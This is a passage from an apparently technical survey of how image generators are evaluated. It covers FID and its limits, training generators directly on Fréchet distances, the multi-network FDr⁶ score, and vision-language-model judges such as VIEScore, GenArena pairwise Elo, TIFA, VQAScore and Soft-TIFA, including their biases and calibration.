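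This direction accounted for two thirds of the increase in FID between 15 and 50 steps. The extra steps improved ImageReward scores but also moved the images further towards simple scenes with one subject, which are less typical of COCO. Part of the increase in FID therefore reflected a real difference from the reference set, but one that does not make an image worse. When Lee and Kim repeated the analysis at 50 steps with DINOv2 features, simple composition was again the largest contributor, at 14%.

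This qualifies Jayasumana and colleagues' argument that FID fails because Inception features are poor and the Gaussian assumption is wrong. Some of the rise in FID may come from the choice of COCO, which a new network would not fix. Lee and Pak found that the density and effective rank of the reference set explained more of the differences between datasets with DINOv2 features than with Inception features. But the reference set can't be the whole explanation, because CMMD also used COCO and improved with extra steps. Lee and Kim did not test Muse, so their results don't show how much each cause contributed there.

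### Blind spots of the newer features

CLIP learned from captions, which rarely mention a malformed hand. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) tested whether CLIP's features could predict people's ratings of visible defects in generated artworks, and concluded that the features do not account for such defects. CMMD did respond to the VQGAN damage, but that damage affected every image, and a few extra fingers in otherwise good pictures would be much harder to detect.

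*Gram-MMD* (2026) compares CMMD with a texture-based measure. It uses 10,125 photographs from KADID-10k, a dataset in which people rated 25 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The researchers sorted the photographs by rating into 125 groups and checked how well each metric reproduced the order. Three versions of the texture measure followed the human order more closely than CMMD. The test shows a weakness in how CMMD responds to blur, noise and similar damage, but not necessarily to the mistakes generators make.

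*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* extends this criticism to DINO, the family of networks that includes DINOv2. It argues that Fréchet distances on CLIP or DINO features share two of FID's problems, because these networks also summarise the whole image in one list of numbers and capture its content more than its appearance. DINOv2's strong results on bedrooms and ImageNet suggest that this loss of information about appearance is often tolerable when ranking whole generators.

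Training data also limits where the newer metrics apply. *M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generated radiology images, points out that CLIP was trained mainly on natural images. The 2023 study left open whether DINOv2 features would suit medical or astronomical images.

Even with better features, the distance still measures how closely generated images match the reference set. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) calls CMMD "the modern standard" but treats it as only a partial guide. Its method is designed to make images more varied than the training data, and CMMD penalises this added variety as it would any other departure from the reference set.

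Generators can also use the newer networks that are meant to evaluate them, as Projected FastGAN did with ImageNet classifiers. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests its method on SeFi-Image, a generator that works in a feature space built on DINOv2. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent check for that generator, since a good FD-DINOv2 score could partly reflect the shared features.

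## Generators that score better than real photographs

Yang and colleagues compared the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with the training photographs and got an FID of 1.68. They scored 22 existing generators and settings in the same way, and 12 of them had a lower (better) FID. The lowest was 1.01, for a generator called BAR-L. People can still tell generated images from photographs, so these scores do not show that the generated images look more real.

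The validation photographs score 1.68 partly because FID measures closeness to the training photographs, which are a different collection. A program that copied training photographs at random would easily beat the validation set. Sampling error also raises the validation set's score, since even random sets of 50,000 training photographs scored 0.85 in Vashist and colleagues' test. The rest of the 1.68 may reflect small differences between the two collections or, as with the Inception Score, the classifier's familiarity with the training photographs.

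### FID as a training loss

For years, developers lowered FID indirectly, by trying new designs and keeping those that scored better. Yang and colleagues instead used the Fréchet distance as a training loss, which means that training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. They call the method FD-loss.

FID was hard to use as a training objective because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images. A training step usually handles about a thousand at most, since the computer must trace how every weight affected every image. Earlier attempts estimated FID from a single small batch. When Yang and colleagues tried this with 1,024 images per batch, the FID of a small generator called pMF-B worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

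Their solution is to keep running averages over many batches but trace only the newest one:

1. Calculate the mean and covariance of the training photographs' features once. The later steps use no real photographs.
2. Generate 50,000 images with the existing generator. Store the average of each feature and the average product of each pair of features.
3. Generate 1,024 new images and calculate the same averages for them. Update each stored average to 0.999 × the old value + 0.001 × the new one.
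4. Calculate the covariances from the stored averages. For each pair of features, this is the average product minus the product of the two averages.
5. Put the results into the FID formula and adjust the generator's weights to lower the distance, treating the old averages as fixed numbers. Return to step 3.

With these settings, the averages mainly reflect the last thousand or so batches, or about a million images. Averaging over more batches steadies the estimate, but it also includes more images from earlier in training, which no longer represent the generator's output. Multiplying the old value by 0.9999 instead of 0.999 worsened the FID from 0.81 to 0.98.

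Training with FD-loss lowered pMF-B's FID from 3.31 to 0.81. Longer training and larger generators lowered the best FID to 0.72. The method also worked on JiT-L, a generator that normally refines an image over 50 steps. When limited to one step, JiT-L produced meaningless images with an FID of 292. After training with FD-loss on Inception features, it produced recognisable images in one step, with an FID of 0.77.

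Yang and colleagues trained nine generators on Inception features. The generators came from three families and had between 89 million and 953 million weights. All nine finished with an FID between 0.72 and 0.79, so FID no longer distinguished between them.

### Fréchet distances on six networks

Yang and colleagues also trained pMF-B on the features of other networks and scored every version with a measure called FDr⁶. For each of six networks, they calculate a ratio:

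ratio = Fréchet distance from generated images to training photographs / Fréchet distance from validation photographs to training photographs

FDr⁶ is the average of the six ratios. Lower is better, and the validation photographs score exactly 1. Ratios are necessary because the networks' raw distances are on very different scales. For the validation photographs, they range from 0.04 with MAE to 56.87 with ConvNeXt, a newer image classifier. The other four networks are Inception-v3, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, learned from images and text.

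The table shows FID, the six ratios and their average for each version of pMF-B.

| Features used in training | FID | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
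| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

For the version trained on Inception features, the first ratio is 0.81 / 1.68, or 0.48. The six ratios add up to 64.86, so their mean is 10.81.

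This version has the best FID in the table, but Yang and colleagues found that it did not produce the best images. Versions trained on newer networks, including SigLIP2, produced objects with better structure despite much worse FIDs. Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled FID but cut FDr⁶ from 13.70 to 5.85.

The average depends heavily on SigLIP2 and CLIP, which contribute 73% of the 10.81. Without them, the ranking reverses. The version trained on Inception features averages 4.44 over the other four networks, and the version trained on SigLIP2 averages 5.16. It may be fairer to leave out the two networks used in training, Inception-v3 and SigLIP2. The averages are then 9.59 and 6.72, so the SigLIP2 version still does better, but by a smaller margin than in FDr⁶.

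Training on ConvNeXt improved both FID and FDr⁶. Yang and colleagues link this to its architecture. ConvNeXt and Inception-v3 are both convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, while the other four networks are transformers. But this ConvNeXt model was also fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs, the same task Inception-v3 was trained on, so the shared task could explain the result equally well.

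The two scores diverge most for JiT-B, the smallest generator in the JiT family. Training on Inception features improved its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but worsened its FDr⁶ from 15.65 to 22.48. FDr⁶ ranged from 4.86 to 22.48 across the nine generators with almost identical FIDs.

### What people preferred

Yang and colleagues also asked 17 people to compare images, and collected 2,929 valid votes. In each trial, voters saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class, in random left–right order, and weren't told the source of either grid. They picked the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side.

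Some trials compared a generator before and after training with FD-loss, using the same starting noise for both. All the trained generators in the study had learned from SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features together. Voters preferred the trained version in all three generator families. The trained JiT generator, which runs its network once per image, beat an original that runs it up to 200 times.

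Other trials compared generators with validation photographs, and voters preferred the photographs. The trained pMF-H, the largest of its family, came closest. Its FID was 0.77, less than half the photographs' 1.68, but its FDr⁶ was 1.89, worse than the photographs' 1. Of the two metrics, only FDr⁶ matched the voters' preference.

The study supports FDr⁶ only on the broad question of whether generated images have caught up with real ones. It did not include the versions trained on Inception or SigLIP2 features alone, so the claim that FID misranks those two still rests on the researchers' own inspection and on FDr⁶ itself. Seventeen people is also a small group, and votes from the same person are not independent.

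### Scores below the sampling floor

An FID of 0.72 is lower than the 0.85 of random training photographs, which seems impossible for 50,000 images. Training on FID does not explain this by itself. It can make the generator's true mean and covariance match the reference exactly, but the evaluation uses 50,000 new images, whose mean and covariance will still differ from the reference by chance.

However, a generator can have less of that chance error than real photographs do. In the earlier example with one feature, the reference is a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. A perfect generator that produces N images has an expected FID of about 1.5/N, of which 1/N comes from the mean and 0.5/N from the spread. A generator with only two outputs, −1 and +1, has the same expected error in its mean, but its spread is almost exactly right in every sample because all its values lie exactly one unit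 from zero. Its expected FID is therefore about 1/N, a third lower than the perfect generator's.

If the two-output generator also produced exactly equal numbers of −1 and +1, its FID would be zero. Balancing the classes lowers FID in a similar way. Yang and colleagues generated exactly 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, whereas Vashist and colleagues drew photographs at random, so the number per class varied and added to the error. A generator with balanced classes and fewer extreme feature values than real photographs could therefore have an FID below 0.85. Neither group tested whether this happened.

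Differences in software could also explain some or all of the 0.13 gap. Both groups compared 50,000 images with statistics from the full ImageNet training set, but each ran its own evaluation, and details such as image resizing can change FID. The two figures therefore do not prove that the generator would score better than the photographs under identical conditions.

### The limits of FDr⁶

Yang and colleagues do not offer FDr⁶ as a replacement for human evaluation. Its value depends on the choice of networks, and it still compares only means and covariances. They also believe that all the networks they tested miss some of the same visible flaws. They ran their human study partly to check that they had not "merely found a broader but still hackable automatic metric".

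They interpret a ratio of 2 as meaning that generated images are perceptually twice as far from the training set as the validation photographs are. But the Fréchet distance is squared, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to a distance about 1.4 times as large in the network's features, and the study doesn't show how that distance relates to what people see.

In a deliberate stress test of the older scores, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The resulting generator had an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, better than the original's 3.31, but its images had obvious defects and unnatural colours. Its FDr⁶ worsened to 50.66. However, the generator had not been trained to lower FDr⁶, so the test does not show how reliable that measure would be as a training target.

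### When FDr⁶ overlaps with the training target

Developers now train generators using several of the networks that FDr⁶ uses. The recommended version of FD-loss combines three of those six networks, SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. The same problem can arise with any score used as a training target, including scores from VLM judges.

For pMF-H, this training lowered the average ratio on the three target networks from 7.65 to 1.09, a fall of 86%. On ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in training, the average fell from 6.09 to 2.69, or 56%. The improvement carried over to these networks, but it was smaller there than the 72% fall in FDr⁶ suggests.

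*Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) applies FD-loss to autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece from a fixed vocabulary of visual codes. It reports average reductions of 41.4% in FID and 52.0% in FDr⁶ over eight comparisons. The paper acknowledges that some of the same networks supply both the loss and the score, so it also measures the distance using the three networks left out of training. The distance fell with all three in every comparison.

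In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the more harmful outcome "Fréchet hacking", in which the target score keeps improving but the images do not. To demonstrate it, they left pMF-B unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern was clearly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They found the same conflict during ordinary training of JiT-B on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%.

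Their remedy is to add a network that changes during training. It starts as a copy of Inception-v3 and learns to maximize the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, while the generator learns to minimize it. The two alternate, much as in a GAN. The network could increase the distance just by scaling up its features, since doubling them quadruples the distance. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues rescale the features so that those of real images always have a variance of about 1 and almost no correlation. When they left this step out, FID rose to 10.69.

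They separately report the average over the three networks not used in training, as FD-r3. The table compares their method with FD-loss on the same three target networks.

| Generator and training | FID | FDr⁶ | FD-r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B, FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B, FD-loss for longer | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| JiT-B, AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| pMF-H, FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
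| pMF-H, AdvFD | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |

In the second row, FD-loss gets as much computing time as AdvFD needs, and all three scores get worse. Prolonged training can evidently damage a generator even on FID, one of the scores it was trained to improve. AdvFD improved every score, including FD-r3, but the gain on FD-r3 was much smaller for pMF-H (7%) than for JiT-B (29%). Gao and colleagues also show sample images with fewer defects, but their main evidence is still a set of Fréchet distances, which doesn't show how much better the images look to people.

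FDr⁶ could eventually fall below 1 as well. For pMF-H trained with FD-loss, three of the six ratios are already below 1: 0.35 for MAE, 0.46 for Inception and 0.57 for ConvNeXt, which was not a target. The CLIP ratio, 5.77, makes up half of the total. A generator that improved mainly on CLIP could reach an average of 1 while people still preferred real photographs.

*Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) reports that training can push the score on any single network below that of real photographs while the images remain visibly fake. Its measure therefore averages over 14 networks. It also replaces the Fréchet distance with a sliced Wasserstein distance, which, like MIND, compares sorted positions along many directions. Real data again scores 1. The trained pMF-H scored 2.05, and further training with the paper's method lowered this to 1.30. PickScore,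 a preference model that the training did not use, gave the new images the higher score in 71.2% of comparisons. This is better evidence than another feature distance, although a preference model only approximates human judgement.

### Adoption and new sources of disagreement

By October 2026, other groups were using FDr⁶ to rank generators. In *FeaTok*, Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) used FDr⁶, which they call gFDr6, as their main measure of quality on ImageNet because of the earlier evidence that FID can misrank modern generators. FeaTok turns images into visual codes by reconstructing a network's features instead of the pixels, and a second network then generates the codes.

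In one of the paper's main comparisons, the ranking depends on the measure. With guidance, FeaTok's best model had an FDr⁶ of 3.08, better than the 4.11 for BAR-L, the strongest earlier generator of this type. On Inception features alone, BAR-L was clearly ahead, with a ratio of 0.61 against FeaTok's 1.09. Three preference models also scored FeaTok's images above BAR-L's, which supports the FDr⁶ ranking.

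FDr⁶ scores still depend on sampling settings. Without guidance, FeaTok beat RAEv2, a diffusion model that works on a trained network's features, by 3.13 to 3.95. With guidance, RAEv2 won by 2.17 to 3.08, although it used far more computation per image.

Different groups sometimes report different scores for the same generator. Yang and colleagues gave BAR-L an FDr⁶ of 3.57, while Zhang and colleagues gave it 4.11, about 15% higher. Their scores for VAR-d30 were almost the same (6.70 and 6.75), so a general difference in code probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Papers can also use different sets of networks. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) reports FDr⁶ for its experiments with FD-loss but FDr⁵ for its main results, and the two cannot be compared directly.

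## How a vision-language model scores an image

A VLM judge, unlike a Fréchet distance, can assess a single image against its prompt. Researchers use it in four main ways: they ask it for a score, ask which of two images is better, ask separate questions about parts of the prompt, or read the probability that it would answer "yes".

### Inputs and outputs

A judge receives instructions along with the images and the prompt, and these instructions often include a rubric that explains what each score means. The judge then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same judge can therefore give the same image a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next.

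The instructions normally specify a fixed answer format so that a program can extract the model's verdict. Researchers rank generators by averaging each one's scores over all the prompts or, for pairwise comparisons, by converting wins and losses into ratings.

### Pointwise scores with a rubric

Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, published an early and widely copied set of instructions for pointwise scoring. They tell the model that it is a professional digital artist and ask for scores with brief reasoning. A text-to-image result takes two requests:

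1. The model receives the image and the prompt, and scores alignment from 0 (does not follow the prompt at all) to 10 (follows it perfectly).
2. The model receives only the image and gives two scores for fidelity. The naturalness score is low for wrong shadows, lighting or distances. The artifact score is low for distortion, watermarks, blurred faces or unusual body parts.

The overall score combines the lowest score from each request:

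overall = √( lowest alignment score × lowest fidelity score )

Suppose an image of an apple with a second stem gets 9 for alignment, 8 for naturalness and 3 for artifacts. The overall score is the square root of the alignment score times the lower of the other two, √(9 × 3), or about 5.2. A plain average would be 6.7. Using the lower score prevents a high naturalness score from making up for the extra stem. A zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero.

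Ku and colleagues left the prompt out of the second request because extra inputs seemed to confuse the model. In their test with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, including the inputs in the fidelity request lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.43 to 0.23 for edited images and from 0.30 to 0.07 for images that combined several subjects. Both tasks have input pictures as well as text, so the test doesn't show that a text prompt alone would have the same effect. Adding an already scored example lowered the fidelity correlation for the later GPT-4o from 0.34 to 0.12 on average over seven tasks. The written reasoning suggested that the judges mixed up the example with the image being scored.

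The written reasoning is part of the method's appeal, but it may not show how the model reached its score. Ku and colleagues define the reasoning as a step before the score, yet their template puts the score first. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that follows a score can justify it but cannot have influenced it.

Pointwise scores are also coarse. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL 8B, an open-weight VLM with about 8 billion weights, score pairs of edited images from 0 to 10. People had already chosen the better image in each pair. The judge scored that image higher in 58.3% of pairs, lower in 18.2%, and the same as the other image in 23.5%.

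### Pairwise choice

GenArena's pairwise comparisons mainly cover image editing, so the judge receives the original picture, the editing instruction and two edited versions, A and B. The judging instructions list four criteria: how well each version follows the editing instruction, how well it preserves the rest of the picture, its overall quality, and the accuracy of any text in it. The judge writes its reasoning on each criterion before giving a score from 1 (B is much better) to 6 (A is much better) and naming the winner.

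The six-point scale has no middle value because Li and colleagues found that judges overuse ties. When ties were allowed, Qwen3-VL 8B rated nearly 40% of the pairs for which people had a clear preference as ties, and it picked the right winner in only 54.9%. When ties were not allowed, it picked the right winner in 83.9%. Breaking the ties at random would have given about 74%, so the judge could often tell apart images that it had rated as equal.

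Pairwise choice introduces position bias, the judge's tendency to pick the image in a particular position (such as the first) regardless of its content. GenArena's instructions tell the judge to ignore the order, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the images in opposite orders. If the judge picks the same image both times, that image wins. If the two answers conflict, the comparison counts as a tie.

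Suppose generators A and B each make an image for the same 100 prompts, and A's image is better for 60 of them. For 30 prompts, the images are so close that the judge picks whichever comes first. For the other 70 it picks correctly, which gives A 42 wins and B 28. If A's image always comes first, A wins 72 comparisons. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, and a choice that changes with the order counts as a tie, A has 42 wins and 30 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 57 points out of 100, much closer to the true 60. The remaining error favours the weaker generator, because ties pull the result towards 50.

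Asking the judge to compare the images in both orders doubles the number of queries. A tie is also ambiguous, since the two images may be equally good or the judge may have a strong position bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but do not report how often the answers conflicted.

### Elo ratings

With many generators, a table of wins and losses is hard to read. Elo ratings, which come from chess, give each generator a single number, R. The difference between two ratings determines the expected share of wins:

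probability that i beats j = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400) )

If two models have equal ratings, each should win 50% of their comparisons. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%, rising to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. In GenArena's ranking for basic edits, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 had a rating of 1162 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 had 1065, so GPT Image 1.5 should win about 64% of their comparisons.

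GenArena calculates all its ratings together using the Bradley–Terry model, rather than updating them after every game as in chess. It chooses the ratings that make the observed results most probable by maximising the sum of W_ij × ln(probability that i beats j) over all pairs. W_ij is the number of times i beat j, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. The order of the comparisons doesn't affect the ratings.

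For only two generators, the best-fitting Elo gap is 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses). In the example above, the true 60–40 split corresponds to 70 points. Showing the images in both orders gives a 57–43 split, or 49 points, while always showing A first gives 164 points. Elo doesn't remove a judge's bias, because it only summarises the judge's verdicts.

Like individual wins, Elo ratings are relative, so adding 500 to every rating wouldn't change the predicted win rates. A single number per generator also can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

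### How pairwise and pointwise judging compared in GenArena

Li and colleagues compared the two formats on collections of image and video pairs for which people had chosen the better of the two. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL 8B agreed with people's choices.

| Task and test set | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, GenAI-Bench | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Image editing, GenAI-Bench | 73.4% | 83.9% |
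| Image editing, EditScore-Bench | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Video generation, GenAI-Bench | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Video generation, VideoGen-RewardBench | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Pairwise judging did better in every row, but part of the gain comes from how the test treats ties. The test counts two equal pointwise scores as a failure, but a forced choice is right half the time even by guessing. On EditScore-Bench, tossing a coin for the 23.5% of comparisons that tied would have raised the pointwise result from 58.3% to about 70%, which is nearly half of the improvement. The share of ties for image generation is not known, but if it was similar, coin tosses alone would have raised the pointwise result from 49.1% to about 61%, as high as the pairwise result.

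Comparing images in pairs also improved two other open-weight judges on image generation, raising GLM 4.6V Flash from 48.2% to 54.7% and InternVL 3.5 8B from 50.7% to 61.9%. None of the three matched VisionReward, a model trained on human preferences, which reached 66.4% with pointwise scores. But UnifiedReward, another specially trained judge, fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench when it switched to pairs.

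GLM 4.6V Flash reached 87.2% on that test with pairwise choice, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 with pointwise scores. Li and colleagues did not report pairwise results for GPT-5, so this comparison is better evidence about the format than about which model is the better judge.

Pairwise verdicts were also more repeatable than pointwise scores. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL 8B five times on the same inputs and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha. To compare the two formats, they converted each pair of pointwise scores into a verdict (A better, B better or tie) and counted only changes of verdict. Alpha was 0.73 for pointwise scoring and 0.86 for pairwise on GenAI-Bench, and 0.58 and 0.71 on EditScore-Bench. A repeatable judge can still be inaccurate, because it may make the same mistake every time.

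Li and colleagues compared two automatic rankings of seven image editors with the ranking from LMArena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous outputs. Both automatic rankings used the prompts of an existing benchmark, GEdit-Bench.

| Image editor | LMArena rank | Pointwise score (rank) | Pairwise Elo (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 1 | 7.10 (4) | 1062 (1) |
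| Flux.2 [dev] | 2 | 7.24 (3) | 1053 (2) |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3 | 7.56 (1) | 992 (4) |
| Flux.1 Kontext [dev] | 4 | 6.00 (7) | 964 (5) |
| GPT Image 1 | 5 | 7.53 (2) | 1034 (3) |
| Bagel | 6 | 6.52 (6) | 890 (7) |
| Step1X-Edit | 7 | 6.70 (5) | 938 (6) |

The Spearman correlation with LMArena was 0.36 for the pointwise scores and 0.86 for the Elo ratings. However, the judges also differed, since GPT-4.1 gave the pointwise scores and Qwen3-VL 8B made the pairwise choices. Most of the pointwise scores came from other research groups' papers, so differences in procedure may have affected them. The comparison also covered only seven editors, and leaving out GPT Image 1 would raise the correlations to 0.54 and 0.94. The pairwise ranking still matches LMArena clearly better, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap comes from the format.

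GenArena uses 6,086 prompts and a larger judge, Qwen3-VL 32B, for its main leaderboard. This judge agreed with people on only 68.0% of individual pairs (the 8B version agreed on 63.6%), but its ranking for basic edits had a correlation of 0.87 with LMArena's. As with the room-redrawing score described earlier, averaging over many prompts cancels much of the error in single verdicts. The correlation was 0.80 for edits that require reasoning and 0.50 for images that combine several reference pictures. Li and colleagues attribute the 0.50 to LMArena's simpler prompts, though they did not test this.

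The leaderboard also shows why one overall rating can mislead. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 ranked second for basic edits but seventh for combining references, where it was 466 points behind GPT Image 1.5. That gap corresponds to Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 winning about 6% of comparisons between the two.

### Breaking the prompt into questions

Neither a score nor a choice between two images shows which part of the prompt the generator missed. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, addressed this by turning each prompt into a short test:

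1. A language model (GPT-3 in the original version) lists the elements of the prompt, such as objects, colours, numbers and positions.
2. For each element it writes two questions with their expected answers. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.
3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. The method discards any question on which the two models disagree.
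4. A visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers questions about pictures, receives the image and the remaining questions.
5. The score is the share of questions that it answers as expected.

The check in step 3 matters because some questions are ambiguous. For "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once with the answer "beach" and once with "ocean". Hu and colleagues had people inspect 1,000 questions that had passed the check, and only 7 were found unreasonable. The published benchmark has 4,081 prompts with about six questions each. The questions fall into 12 categories, so a developer can see, for example, that a generator handles colours well but often miscounts.

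A wrong answer can still count against an image more than once. If the dog is missing, it makes little sense to ask whether it is wet or standing. A later method, the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), therefore arranges the questions in a dependency graph, where a question about the dog's fur depends on there being a dog. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) objects that such scores mainly reward an image for containing whatever the prompt mentions. For the prompt "a runner as fast as a cheetah", the question "is there a cheetah?" would reward a picture with an unwanted cheetah.

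### Reading the probability of "yes"

Lin, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that splitting a prompt into separate questions often destroys its meaning. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG generated the questions "is the someone talking angrily?" and "is the someone talking on the phone?". Both could get a "yes" even if the angry person in the picture was not the one on the phone.

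VQAScore gives a vision-language model the image and one question about the entire prompt: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its next token, rather than the written answer, so it can take any value between 0 and 1.

Scoring an image by the model's probability of answering "yes" keeps information that a written answer loses. A model writes "yes" whether that probability is 0.51 or 0.99, and some models answer "yes" far too often. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, answered "yes" to 80% of one set of questions whose correct answer was "no". The probability can still separate a confident "yes" from a doubtful one. *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) makes the same case against written scores, since judges often give most images similar numbers, such as 90, whether or not the images match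 their prompts. The method also doesn't depend on random sampling, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Lin and colleagues tested the methods on Winoground, a set of puzzles, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A method passes a puzzle only if it picks the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. With the same VQA model, VQAScore passed 46.0% of the puzzles, TIFA 16.0% and DSG 9.8%. People passed 85.5%, and random guessing would pass 16.7%.

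Lin and colleagues used their own VQA model, CLIP-FlanT5. Many VLMs process the image before the question, so the question can't affect how they represent the image. In CLIP-FlanT5, the image and the question influence each other. This seems to help, because VQAScore passed only 29.8% of the puzzles when it used LLaVA-1.5. All these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current VLM would achieve.

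VQAScore measures only alignment, meaning how well the image matches the prompt. A picture of an apple with two stems still shows "an apple", so the defect doesn't necessarily lower the score. A low score also doesn't show which requirement the image missed.

### Soft-TIFA

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combines TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's probabilities. Its 800 prompts follow fixed templates, and each contains 3 to 10 "atoms", which are its objects, attributes, numbers and relations. For example, "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has 10. The questions can also come from templates, so no language model has to write them and every atom gets exactly one. The judge, Qwen3-VL 8B, gives the probability of the correct answer to each question, and the paper's scoring method, Soft-TIFA, averages these probabilities.

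Suppose the prompt is "three green apples" and the image shows two. The judge gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.95 for apples, 0.90 for green and 0.20 for three.

| Way of combining the answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of likely answers that are correct, as in TIFA | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.20) / 3 | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean | (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20)^(1/3) | 0.56 |
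| Lowest value | – | 0.20 |

The geometric mean better reflects the missed requirement. An image that scored 0.68 on all three questions would have the same arithmetic mean as this one, but its geometric mean would be 0.68 instead of 0.56. Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many atoms a generator gets right and the geometric mean to estimate how often it gets the whole prompt right.

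Even the geometric mean is lenient, especially for long prompts. If nine requirements have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.20, the mean is 0.81, but a person who accepts only images that meet every requirement would give this image zero for failing the last one. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean was accordingly higher than the human score for all eight generators in the study. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it was 44.6%, while people accepted 31.0% of the images.

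Kamath and colleagues found that the geometric mean separated correct from incorrect images slightly better than VQAScore did with the same judge. This seems to contradict the Winoground result, but GenEval 2's templates produce clear questions for simple prompts, while a language model wrote the Winoground questions and had to interpret awkward sentences. Soft-TIFA therefore suits prompts built for it and may not work as well on prompts people write freely.

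The judge can also favour a generator that learned from a related model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, trained generators with feedback from Qwen3-VL 32B and evaluated them with Soft-TIFA, whose official judge belongs to the same family, so they repeated the evaluation with InternVL3.5, a judge from another family. Kamath and colleagues recommend open-weight judges because a company can change or withdraw a closed model such as GPT-4o, and nobody can then reproduce the scores.

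### Calibrating a judge

A judge's probability is most useful if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A researcher can then accept the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to people. Asking the judge to state its confidence doesn't ensure calibration. GenArena instructs the judge to give a confidence between 0 and 1 but also tells it that most comparisons should fall between 0.2 and 0.5, so the stated confidence partly reflects the instructions.

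The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Verdicts are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If a judge is 90% confident in a group of verdicts but only 75% of them are right, that group's gap is 0.15.

Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, improve calibration without changing the judge itself. They ask the same question with several differently worded instructions, such as one that addresses the judge as a photographer and one that addresses it as a graphic designer. An earlier method for text, the Bayesian prompt ensemble, gives each wording one fixed weight. Their version lets the weights depend on the kind of image:

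1. Sort a large collection of unlabelled images into groups with similar CLIP features.
2. Take a small set of image pairs for which people have chosen the better one, and record the probability that each wording gives to the human choice.
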